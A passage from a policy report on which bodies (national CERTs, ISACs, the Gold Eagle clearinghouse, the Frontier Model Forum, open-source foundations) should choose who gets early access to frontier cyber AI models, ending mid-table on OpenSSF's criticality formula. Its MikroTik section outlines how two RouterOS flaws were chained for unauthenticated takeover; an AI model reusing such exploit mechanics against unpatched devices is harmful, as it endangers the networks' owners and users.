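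China's rules on vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, give reporters less choice. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours, whether or not it has a fix. The ministry's platform passes the information on to CNCERT and to a police-run center. Researchers may not give an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced this sharing through public documents in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. They concluded that flaws could reach the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules were probably one reason Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. That is an inference from timing, though the state has a clear incentive to exploit the flaws it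 receives.

The industry ministry also showed that it would enforce the rules. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging component used worldwide, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain the component. The ministry suspended a partnership with the division because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

European law now has a milder version of the same problem. Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to notify a national CERT and ENISA simultaneously of flaws that attackers are already exploiting. While the EU was negotiating the law, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that governments could misuse such a collection of unpatched flaws for intelligence or surveillance. The European duty is much narrower than the Chinese one because it covers only flaws already being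 exploited. Whether the experts' worry is justified in a given country depends on which agencies its CERT has close ties to.

In *National CSIRTs and Their Role in Computer Security Incident Response* (2015), Robert Morgus and colleagues argued that national teams should stay out of intelligence and law-enforcement agencies because their work depends on trust. The reasoning is persuasive, but there is little direct evidence that people stop reporting incidents to teams housed in intelligence agencies. Britain's NCSC, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, continues to receive reports, and ransomware victims may care more about getting help quickly than about which agency provides it.

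### The case for closeness

The NCSC also provides the best counterexample to WannaCry. In May 2019 Microsoft fixed BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that could have let malware spread between machines in the same way, and credited the NCSC with reporting it. The flaw would have been valuable to GCHQ. A team outside the intelligence agencies might not have had the people to find it.

Britain's earlier national team, CERT-UK, began in the Cabinet Office in 2014. Two years later the government merged it into the new center at GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, to put classified knowledge and public advice in one place. Australia, Canada and New Zealand have since made similar choices, so the United States is the only one of the five English-speaking intelligence allies that keeps its main civilian team outside its signals intelligence agency.

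A response team's closeness to intelligence agencies helps it vet applicants for early AI access. An NCSC official can ask colleagues whether a foreign intelligence service has people inside an applicant organization, while JPCERT/CC would have to wait for someone to tell it.

GCHQ has tried to answer the objection about delay. In 2018 it published its process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw it has found. The default is to disclose, and the head of the NCSC chairs the committee that oversees the process. That gives the defenders real influence, though outsiders can't check individual decisions.

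France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has no offensive mission and does not share a chief with the intelligence services, but it meets them and the military's cyber command in a joint coordination center. This gives France some of the benefit of a shared chief, because warnings can reach ANSSI while its reports stay in its own files. A developer or foreign company would probably find it easier to trust ANSSI with a list of unpatched flaws than an agency with a shared chief, but it would still have to take ANSSI's word about what its officials share at those meetings.

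### Pressure from ministers and sanctions

A national response team that is separate from the intelligence services can still face political pressure. In November 2020 President Trump fired Christopher Krebs, CISA's first director, after Krebs contradicted his claims of election fraud, and in 2025 Trump ordered an investigation of Krebs. In October 2022 Germany's interior minister removed the BSI's president, Arne Schönbohm, after a satirical television program linked him to an association with alleged Russian ties. A later review found no grounds for disciplining him. Officials who have seen such cases may hesitate to refuse early AI access to a company the minister likes.

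Outsiders can't always find out whether a national response team made a decision independently. Kaspersky could obtain minutes from the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. But in 2023 India largely exempted CERT-In, its national response team, from its freedom of information law, an exemption that mostly covers intelligence and security agencies. An Indian company that CERT-In declined to recommend for early access would have trouble learning why.

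Sanctions have also divided the teams. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST, the global forum of response teams, suspended its members in Russia and Belarus. FIRST is a US-registered nonprofit, and Western governments had just imposed sweeping sanctions. Members use the forum to find a counterpart abroad quickly, for example when a hijacked server in Minsk is attacking a hospital in Ohio. The suspension makes it harder for teams in Russia and Belarus and teams elsewhere to reach each other. Earlier that month, ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, had refused a Ukrainian request to disconnect Russian domains, saying its role required neutrality.

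The UN norm forbids attacks on response teams but doesn't require anyone to cooperate with them, so it doesn't settle who was right. Some of the suspended teams answered to governments that few members could by then trust with an unpatched flaw. But FIRST suspended members by country, so a bank's response team in Moscow was suspended along with any state body.

FIRST's suspension of Russian teams matters more now that Anthropic accepts full FIRST membership as a credential for its Red Team tier. FIRST designed its admission process to build a network for handling incidents, but the process now also helps determine who may use a model to write exploits. Anthropic presumably wouldn't serve Russian teams anyway, but a later suspension could remove the credential from teams in a country it does serve.

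### What European teams did with early access

National CERTs began 2026 as applicants for early AI access. Anthropic's first group in April included no EU-based body, according to Semafor's *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*. ENISA gained access in the June expansion of Project Glasswing. Business Today, citing Bloomberg, reported that CERT-In would also get access, along with the Indian software companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services.

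OpenAI took longer to grant access. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* reports that the EU gained it in July after months of asking. ENISA then found four flaws in software that EU institutions use. The worst was in Vulnerability-Lookup, a vulnerability-tracking program that Luxembourg's response team develops. Its account-recovery links could be reused, so an attacker with an old link could reset the password and take over the account. The maintainers have fixed all four flaws.

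The larger test is a joint review by ENISA and CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions. They examined 27 software projects with several frontier models, including OpenAI's. According to OpenAI, the projects' maintainers, who knew the code best, assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95 percent as genuine. That is slightly higher than the 90.6 percent that reviewers confirmed in Anthropic's own scan of open-source projects. The sample is small, though, and OpenAI's summary covers only the issues that maintainers had assessed. It omits the share that were serious and the number that maintainers have repaired.

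CERT Polska's work on MikroTik routers is more informative because attackers were exploiting the flaws at the time. The team used GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol through an OpenAI program for government agencies, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication* (2026). It identified six flaws in RouterOS, the software that runs the routers. An attacker could combine two of them to take over a device without a password.

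The attack went through SSH, a standard way to log in to a machine remotely. Normally, the client and router agree on encryption keys, then the router checks who the user is before it accepts commands. If an attacker asked for new keys during the identity check, a vulnerable router skipped the rest of the check and began accepting commands. The attacker then had a connection but no account. The other flaw gave the attacker full control. The router passed the username to a login program, and a name beginning with a hyphen changed how that program read its instructions.

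MikroTik released patches on September 3, sooner than CERT Polska expected. Attackers had been using the combination of flaws since at least September 2. CERT Polska's researchers compared the new software with the old and saw that it now rejected certain usernames. They matched this with logs posted online by puzzled administrators. Within an hour they had identified the second flaw and sent MikroTik a working demonstration (CERT Polska, *MikroTrick*, 2026). On September 5 a scan by the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit, found at least 122,500 MikroTik devices that accepted SSH connections from the internet, though it did not test how many were vulnerable.

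The models evidently helped, but attackers still got to this combination before users had a patch. The stakeholders ENISA (2026) consulted in the summer had worried about this. OpenAI credits the researchers with directing the work and testing the findings on real systems. A bank with the same model might have found the same holes in its routers, but it would have been less likely to have a working relationship with the manufacturer or an audience of network administrators ready to act on its warning.

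### CISA and the NSA

According to press reports in April 2026, the NSA was using Mythos while CISA did not have access. Later information is consistent with those reports but does not prove them. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, written around the time ENISA was admitted, mentions earlier reports that the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, was using the model to find and patch flaws in government systems. On June 3, CISA's acting director was still promising AI access to the agency's federal partners, though CISA itself may have had some access by then.

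If the reports were right, the NSA, which also attacks foreign networks, had the model before CISA, whose whole job is defense. There may be an ordinary explanation. President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a civilian agency had less room to make an exception than one with classified work. The NSA also had far more people able to use the model. But the order of access matters because the NSA had weeks to learn about flaws that CISA could not see, and the public cannot know how many of those flaws were reported to vendors.

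CISA would have struggled to make full use of the model in any case. It lost about a third of its staff in 2025, going from roughly 3,400 people to 2,400, and the hiring that began in 2026 has not yet made up the loss. In April 2025, its contract for running the CVE catalog, which response teams everywhere rely on, came within a day of lapsing. In this condition, CISA could give a developer the names of hospitals, but it could hardly vet thousands of applicants in the few months of early access.

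### Capacity in Europe

ENISA has a better claim to independence than most bodies in the table because it is not attached to an intelligence agency and no single government can give it orders. But it is small, and by September it was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* describes as a demanding job for an organization of its size. A shared EU capacity to evaluate such models should open in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse*. Britain spread the work across government departments, which found more than 400 flaws in hackathons with frontier models, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*.

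Early access did not protect the EU's institutions from attack. According to Clubic, ENISA and CERT-EU had used advanced models since July to monitor the institutions continuously. On October 22 the European Commission detected an attack that forced it to take several applications offline. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) reports that the attackers had used an AI tool anyone could download. Politico identified the tool as ARTEX, a program for finding weaknesses in computer systems.

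CERT-EU's handling of the attack fairly represents how such teams operate. In early November it warned the public about ARTEX and mentioned similar activity against the bodies it protects. The Commission did not confirm its own incident until November 19, after Politico had reported it. Other organizations got the technical warning two weeks before the public learned who the victim was. Victims want this discretion, but it also makes a CERT hard for outsiders to check.

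Patching is slow in Europe too. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports an ENISA survey in which 45 percent of companies that run IT systems for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. A regional hospital may depend on such a company. A CERT that knows which of these companies patch slowly could make better use of early access by pressing them to patch than by running another scan.

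### Which decisions a CERT could take

In July the Commission gave ENISA the task of helping to define a "European blueprint" of conditions under which public and private organizations can use advanced cyber models. This is the closest any of these bodies has come to deciding who gets early access. ENISA depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for its own access, which OpenAI took months to grant. This dependence gives the agency a reason to avoid conditions the companies would dislike, though nobody has suggested that it has influenced the agency.

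Dependence on Washington is harder to fix. Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, told Clubic in June that France's certification scheme for cloud services reduces the risk of a foreign "kill switch" but can't guarantee access to a technology if a government blocks its export. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that EU agencies have been testing such models on secure infrastructure. US officials could not switch these models off, but the models raise security questions of their own.

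A national CERT is well suited to nominating organizations and verifying what they say about themselves, but poorly placed to supervise them because it can't see how they use the model. A CERT outside the intelligence services can still ask them whether they have concerns about a particular applicant.

Hospitals report break-ins to a CERT because they expect help and discretion, so the CERT holds the country's best record of past incidents. *Asymmetry by Design* would count that record as evidence about an applicant. But a hospital that expected its record to count against its application would have a reason not to report the next break-in. A CERT that vets applicants for early access should therefore keep its incident files away from the staff who do the vetting, and tell applicants so, even though those files contain some of the most useful evidence it has.

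## Industry bodies and information-sharing centers as deciders

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) holds secrets similar to those a CERT holds, but the companies that report their break-ins to it usually also pay for it and sit on its board. The first ISACs grew out of Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Clinton signed in May 1998. In it, he directed officials to encourage the owners of banks, power grids and telephone networks to set up a center that would collect reports of attacks, remove identifying details and warn everyone else. He left the design to the companies. The directive described a single center, but most industries preferred their own, and the United States now has more than 20.

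Choosing organizations for early AI access would be much harder for an ISAC than admitting, refusing and expelling members, as it already does, because it screens members to find out whether they can be trusted with a warning.

### How the banks' center works

FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information-sharing center, opened in 1999 and now has members in dozens of countries. A bank, insurer, credit union or broker joins by showing that it is a genuine financial firm. A license largely proves this, so FS-ISAC relies on checks that regulators have already made.

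FS-ISAC's membership fees depend on the size of the institution. In the mid-2010s they ranged from a few hundred dollars a year for a small bank to roughly $50,000 for the top tier, which included more user accounts and more analyst support. The main benefits described in FS-ISAC's *What we do* are shared intelligence and joint practice in responding to incidents.

Suppose an analyst at one bank finds a fake invoice that installs malware. She posts the sender's address and the file's fingerprint to the bank's ISAC, with or without the bank's name, and other members block both within the hour. She also labels the post using the Traffic Light Protocol, a common code for confidentiality. Red limits a message to the people who receive it, amber to their organizations and sometimes their clients, and green to the wider security community, while clear lets anyone see it. An ISAC can suspend or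 expel a member that breaks these rules, but has no reason to announce the penalty.

Companies share more readily because of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects a company from lawsuits over threat information it shares in the prescribed way, exempts that information from freedom of information requests, and lets competitors exchange it without breaking antitrust law. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, it also covers defensive monitoring that might otherwise violate wiretapping rules. The act lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. Congress has since renewed it for short periods, and as of November 2026 it was due to expire in December.

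FS-ISAC could tell Anthropic within minutes whether an applicant is a real bank and perhaps whether it has been a reliable member. It would know less about whether an intruder could reach the model through the bank's network, because members don't have to let the center inspect their systems.

### What happened when the states' center lost federal money

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments. New York State started it in 2003, and the nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs it. For most of its history, membership was free because CISA paid for much of the work, so a town with one computer technician got the same warnings as California.

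In March 2025 CISA cut about $10 million in funding for MS-ISAC and a sister center for election offices. It had already stopped supporting the election center. The federal agreement ended on September 30. The Center for Internet Security used its own money to cover part of the gap for several months, then began charging members based on their budgets.

If MS-ISAC had been choosing local governments for early AI access, the federal government could have closed that route by cutting the center's funding, without rejecting any town. Charging members fees to replace the funding would also have changed who was on the list, since the local governments least able to afford security staff were the most likely to drop out. FS-ISAC avoids this danger because its members fund it, but its largest members pay the most.

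### The AI center that the government planned

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an ISAC for artificial intelligence, which would be the first ISAC built around a technology instead of an industry. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director, MeriTalk reported. It would share information about AI security threats among critical-infrastructure sectors. The threats could include attacks that use AI, such as autonomous malware, and weaknesses in the models themselves, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

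Layoffs at CISA hampered the plan from the start. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, the agency's senior cybersecurity official, said a draft memo was circulating among the agencies but gave no completion date. He called the work an "ongoing policy dialogue" (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). According to CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel*, Andersen wanted to avoid a government center that ran parallel to industry's efforts. No public launch appears to have followed.

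A private organization at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida already uses the name "AI-ISAC." *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced it in October 2025, along with a free webinar whose speakers included two former Homeland Security employees. The announcement did not claim that the organization was the center in the Action Plan. Any private group can call itself an ISAC, so a developer that accepted "AI-ISAC membership" as a credential would first have to find out which organization had granted it.

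In 2025 Homeland Security disbanded the council through which infrastructure companies had advised it. In July 2026 CISA announced a successor, ANCHOR-CI, which has four types of council and an initial term of two years (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). These councils could propose criteria for early AI access, but they can only advise.

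### Gold Eagle and the clearinghouse

Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse that section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 called for. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with the AI industry and infrastructure operators, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse was to confirm flaws, coordinate patches and stop people from scanning the same software twice.

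The White House announced an AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities on July 14, 2026, twelve days late, and an official said it was already receiving and checking flaws. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that it is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA.

CISA's description in August was narrower. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes software that sorts incoming reports, removes duplicates and checks that flaws are real. Reports that meet the rules for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon's CERT Coordination Center. The name Gold Eagle therefore refers to both a partnership of agencies and companies and the software that screens reports before they reach VINCE.

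A high ranking from Gold Eagle does not oblige anyone to fix a vulnerability. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) described the program as mainly a way to coordinate, and noted that officials had not named the agency in charge of daily operations.

The members are also unclear. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that when reporters asked which companies belonged, the White House would only describe them as "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies". Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, said that developers of open-source AI models were included, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. Those are different groups, since the volunteers who maintain a logging tool don't usually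 build AI models. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part.

Security specialists interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive a month after the launch liked the idea of telling operators which patches matter most, but doubted much of the rest. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, said that researchers and software makers had trusted Carnegie Mellon's CERT Coordination Center for decades and had working relationships with CISA, but had neither with the Treasury. The Treasury's best qualification was probably that large banks were among the first to use Mythos. Moussouris also thought the center had too few analysts, and warned that a single store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers.

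Alex Stamos, security chief of a company that sells AI code security, argued that the private sector was managing well and that the government should restaff CISA. He has a commercial interest in that view. So does another critic, Dan Lorenc, whose company Chainguard runs its own hub for coordinating work on flaws, though Lorenc also hoped to work with Gold Eagle. Neither man's interest weakens the point about staffing.

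Infostart's *Kínos lépésre kényszerült a Fehér Ház* (2026) reported that in November the administration dismissed Cairncross, who had presented the clearinghouse to the press, saying that he lacked the abilities the job required. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, temporarily replaced him. The following week, Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reported an incident at the Treasury bureau that tracks financial crime. Flaw reports are stored in Carnegie Mellon's system, so the incident may not have affected them, but it won't help the Treasury win researchers' trust.

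Gold Eagle also depends on the 2015 sharing act. At the launch, a senior official told reporters that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the act were not renewed. Without it, companies might hesitate to give a government office details of vulnerabilities in their own products.

### Whether Gold Eagle picks trusted partners

In July Constantin linked Gold Eagle to the government's approval of Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists. The order covers partner selection separately, in section 3, and National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* concluded that the launch left that process unchanged. The dates support this, because officials began sending developers the names of cleared partners on June 25, nearly three weeks before Gold Eagle opened.

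The two could still overlap in practice. The same officials worked on both, and the government has not released Gold Eagle's terms. An official told The Record that Mythos and similar models would help find flaws for the clearinghouse, whose engineers come partly from industry. A company that lends engineers to that team may therefore learn to use the model before its competitors, even if it is not on an access list.

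### Sharing a flaw is easier than sharing a model

When Glasswing's members found a flaw that also threatened other organizations, they were not at first clearly free to warn them. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its terms to let partners share Mythos findings with organizations outside the program, including community and regional banks, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, welcomed the change and urged OpenAI to do the same. He wanted large organizations with Mythos to be free to warn smaller ones running the same systems.

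The change gave those smaller banks useful information without giving them the model. The difference matters for who should decide:

| | One finding | Model access |
|---|---|---|
| What the recipient can do | Protect or attack systems with that flaw | Look for new flaws in almost any software |
| How long the danger lasts | Until users have patched | As long as the account stays open |
| Who should get it | Everyone who runs the software | Those who can use the model well and guard it |
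| What the sender must check | That the recipient is affected and discreet | Skill, security, authority over the systems, and conduct over time |

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is built to share findings. It can reach thousands of members in an hour, and its licenses and the color codes that limit further sharing are roughly the right checks. But a warning sent to 5,000 banks will probably leak, so an ISAC should usually wait until a fix exists or include instructions for reducing the risk in the meantime.

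Sharing model access depends much more on the weakest member's security than sharing threat information does. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* argues that restricting a model to selected defenders makes them targets, so the program's safety depends on how well each partner protects itself. A bank that qualified for FS-ISAC by showing a license has not shown that it can protect itself against such attacks. IAPS also puts the cost of running Mythos at about 25 times that of smaller models, more than many members could pay.

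It might be better for a developer to admit the ISAC itself, much as it could admit a security company that serves small hospitals. The center's staff could run the model on software that many members use, with the software makers' permission. There is some demand for this kind of work at FS-ISAC, where the supply chain was one of four priorities that emerged after the chief executive consulted more than 250 people over 100 days about the center's strategy. OpenAI's April plan for cyber access similarly included smaller infrastructure providers that it would reach through others, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. The center would then answer to the developer as a defender and would not have to rank its own members.

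### When members judge their rivals

If an ISAC chooses organizations for early access, its members will be judging their competitors. Banks have shared warnings through FS-ISAC for more than 25 years, which suggests that rivalry is manageable. But banks lose almost nothing by sharing a warning. When a developer has only 150 places, a place given to a rival may leave a member without one.

Founders of new bodies begin with companies like themselves. In May 2026 AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo set up their own ISAC for communications (McCann, 2026, *US Comms Giants Unite for New Cyber Initiative*). Their networks carry much of the country's traffic, so the choice is easy to defend, but no rural phone cooperative was among the founders. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a group led by chief executives, had nearly 50 leading companies before it added six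 sectors in November, including healthcare. It expects to add small companies too, according to Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*.

Membership fees exclude some small organizations and give an ISAC a reason to please the members that pay them. An ISAC that tells Anthropic that a member paying $50,000 has poor security may lose that money.

Some of these problems have practical remedies. The center's staff could handle applications without showing them to other members. A developer could accept a center's assessment of organizations that aren't members, and pay for the checks. Membership could be one of several forms of evidence, as Anthropic already treats membership of FIRST.

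Antitrust law sets a firmer limit. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who jointly refuse to deal with another company may violate it. Three Supreme Court cases involved situations similar to that of a rejected defender.

In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court struck down a news cooperative's rules that made it much harder for a newspaper to join if it competed with an existing member. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had told its member firms to cut their private telephone lines to a Dallas securities dealer and refused to tell him why. The Court held that the exchange's legal duty to regulate its members did not excuse cutting him off without notice or a hearing.

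The third case is more favorable to industry bodies. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of office-supply stores had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court would not automatically condemn the expulsion unless the expelled store showed that the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something stores needed to compete.

Early access to a cyber model could meet that test for some applicants, such as a consulting firm that bids against Booz Allen. A community bank would have a weaker case, since customers rarely choose a bank by how quickly it finds flaws. The test also depends on whether applicants can get a comparable model another way, because an ISAC doesn't control anything essential if they can go straight to OpenAI.

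The 2015 act protects competitors who exchange threat information or assist each other against a threat, and an ISAC might argue that choosing defenders counts as assistance. But the act does not permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists. It therefore protects the sharing of findings, while its protection for jointly selecting defenders is doubtful.

An ISAC can reduce the risk by publishing its criteria, giving reasons for refusals and letting someone outside the industry hear appeals. It can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The safest course is to supply facts and leave the decision to the developer, because a single company can generally choose its own customers.

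### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers have their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Under a voluntary March 2025 agreement, members share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities, including offensive cyber skills. In April 2026, three of the founders were also using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

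The Frontier Model Forum has not publicly taken part in choosing defenders. Its *AI-Cyber Workstream* covers shared methods for testing models and common risk thresholds. The Forum also has no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to a presentation hosted by NIST, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*.

A forum of developers would be a poor judge of hospitals or banks, because it has none among its members. Some members also compete with the security companies that want access. Aspen Digital argues that no single organization should decide who gets advanced access, and that standards should come out of a public debate among everyone affected, as the standards for disclosing software flaws did. A forum of developers could contribute technical thresholds to that debate but could hardly replace it.

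The Forum could help stop a firm from moving to OpenAI after Anthropic has expelled it. The Forum's agreement already covers potential threat actors, so it might allow a warning about that firm if each developer reviewed the evidence and made its own decision. If the members instead agreed to refuse everyone on a shared list, their agreement would be close to a boycott. An applicant reported by mistake could then be refused by every major developer without learning why, which is the same complaint the Dallas dealer had about the stock exchange.

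## Who speaks for open-source software

The staff of a banking ISAC know who its members are, but nobody keeps a membership list for open-source software. Anyone may read, copy and change its code, and companies build it into their products without asking or paying. In most commercial products, most lines of code are open source, according to *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem*. Each project's maintainers decide which changes go in. Some do this as part of a job at Red Hat or Google. Many others are volunteers in different countries who have never met.

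The data-transfer tool curl shows why this is awkward for whoever decides. Daniel Stenberg founded it almost thirty years ago, and perhaps thirty billion copies now run in phones, cars, televisions and servers. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), about 25 people attended the project's annual meeting in May, five of them maintainers. No company owns curl, and it belongs to no umbrella organization. It would pass Anthropic's test of 100 million people by any method, but it has no head office to sign a contract or run background checks. An AI developer has to vet the maintainers one by one or deal with an organization that claims to represent people like them.

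### Foundations, distributors and code hosts

| Body | What it controls | Whom it answers to | Money from companies that hand out AI access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation | Legal home, trademarks and funds for projects such as Linux and Kubernetes | Corporate members, who appoint most of its board | Yes |
| Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation | Security guidance, audits and training | Its member organizations | Yes |
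| Alpha-Omega, also part of the Linux Foundation | Security grants, and the choice of projects to help | Its funders | Yes |
| Apache Software Foundation | Servers, trademarks and release rules for Apache projects | Individual members, who elect the board | Yes |
| Python Software Foundation | Python's trademarks and its main package store | Members, who elect the board | Yes, through sponsors |
| Distributors, such as Red Hat and Debian | The versions that many servers install | Customers, or volunteers in Debian's case | Varies |
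| GitHub | The accounts and repositories of most projects | Microsoft, its owner | Microsoft sells Mythos through its cloud |

The foundations have less control over code than the table might suggest. The Linux Foundation pays Linus Torvalds, but he and the other maintainers decide what goes into Linux. A foundation can sign a contract, hold money and confirm that someone maintains a project.

GitHub could confirm that faster, because its records show who can change a project's code. But having that access doesn't prove that someone is trustworthy. In 2024 a developer discovered a back door in xz-utils, a compression library found in most Linux systems. The person who planted it had spent more than two years winning the trust of the project's tired maintainer, and by then was also listed on GitHub as a maintainer, with the right to publish new versions.

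Linux distributors already run something close to an access list. Anyone who finds a serious flaw in Linux software can report it to a private mailing list called linux-distros, so that distributors can prepare fixes before the flaw becomes public. Members can keep the flaw secret for at most 14 days. To join, a distributor needs a public record of fixing flaws promptly and an established outsider to vouch for it. The published criteria are based on how an applicant handled earlier warnings, which is a better guide to its conduct than a business registration.

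European law has introduced another candidate, the "open-source software steward". The Cyber Resilience Act defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source products intended for commercial use and ensures their viability, as quoted in OSADL's *What are "Open Source Stewards" in the scope of the CRA?* An individual cannot be a steward. In *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, the law firm BCLP says it thinks the definition covers the Eclipse, Linux and Apache foundations.

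The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires a steward to document a cybersecurity policy that covers how a product's developers handle flaws. Market authorities can order a steward to correct failures, according to OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist*, but can't fine it, according to the compliance vendor Sorena. An AI developer could reasonably take steward status as evidence that a foundation has a process for handling flaws and a regulator who can check it. But the status doesn't authorize the foundation to speak for maintainers, who have no vote on their steward. From Stenberg's description, curl appears to have no steward.

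### What the AI developers paid for

On March 17, 2026, three weeks before Glasswing began, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million for open-source security, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF would manage. OpenSSF (2026) named the donors as Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Google DeepMind, GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. GitHub also added $5.5 million in cloud credits and funding to its own fund, according to *Tech Giants Commit $12.5 Million to Linux Foundation Effort*, from the news aggregator Particle.news.

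Anthropic gave more when it announced Glasswing on April 7, donating $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to Apache. The Apache Software Foundation (2026) said its donation would support its infrastructure, security and community. The foundations also fund one another, so money from an AI developer can reach a project through several organizations. For example, Alpha-Omega provided the first funding for an Apache program in 2025 (Apache Software Foundation, 2025).

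These sums are useful but small for the job. If Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF split the $12.5 million equally among the 680 projects to which Anthropic had reported flaws by November, each would get about $18,000. Pulse 2.0's *Linux Foundation* quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, as saying in the announcement that "Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He wanted OpenSSF's staff to help maintainers sort through the reports.

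The Linux Foundation was the only nonprofit among Glasswing's eleven named outside partners. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, its chief executive, Zemlin (2026), promised that maintainers would get the tools for free. Alpha-Omega handled the offers, and one went to Stenberg. He signed the contract, waited for weeks, and then heard there was a hitch. Eventually someone who already had access offered to scan curl for him and send a report. In June, according to SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release*, Anthropic still listed maintainers of critical open-source software among the groups it hoped to add.

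Nobody has shown that the grants changed how any foundation behaves, but a foundation that depends on these donors has a reason to keep quiet when they fall behind on their promises. Stenberg, whose project belongs to no foundation, spoke publicly about such a delay. That may only reflect his temperament, but it suggests that an AI developer should hear from some maintainers directly.

The complaint that the White House left open-source developers out of its August preview was about makers of open AI models, not people like Stenberg. The framework covers only closed models and states that it does not restrict open ones after release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that makers of open models worried customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have official approval.

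Maintainers of ordinary software have a separate grievance, because the framework should also govern who becomes a trusted partner. No public account mentions a software foundation at the preview, and no foundation signed the September letter, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation, asking for publication.

### Choosing projects by formula

A decider could avoid relying on representatives by measuring which projects matter most. The best-known attempt is OpenSSF's *Criticality Score*, which rates a project from 0 (least critical) to 1 (most critical) using ten signals:

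C = (1 / Σα) × Σ [ α × log(1 + S) / log(1 + max(S, T)) ]

S is the value of a signal, α is its weight, and T is a threshold beyond which a higher value does not raise the score. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 10 contributors to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The formula multiplies each result by its weight, adds the products, and divides by the sum of the weights, which is 8.5.

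The table applies it to two projects. The first is Kubernetes, which runs software across many servers, and its figures come from an example that OpenSSF published. The second is an invented but typical C library that is 20 years old, nearly finished, and has ten contributors.

| Signal | Weight | Threshold | Kubernetes | Points | Small library | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
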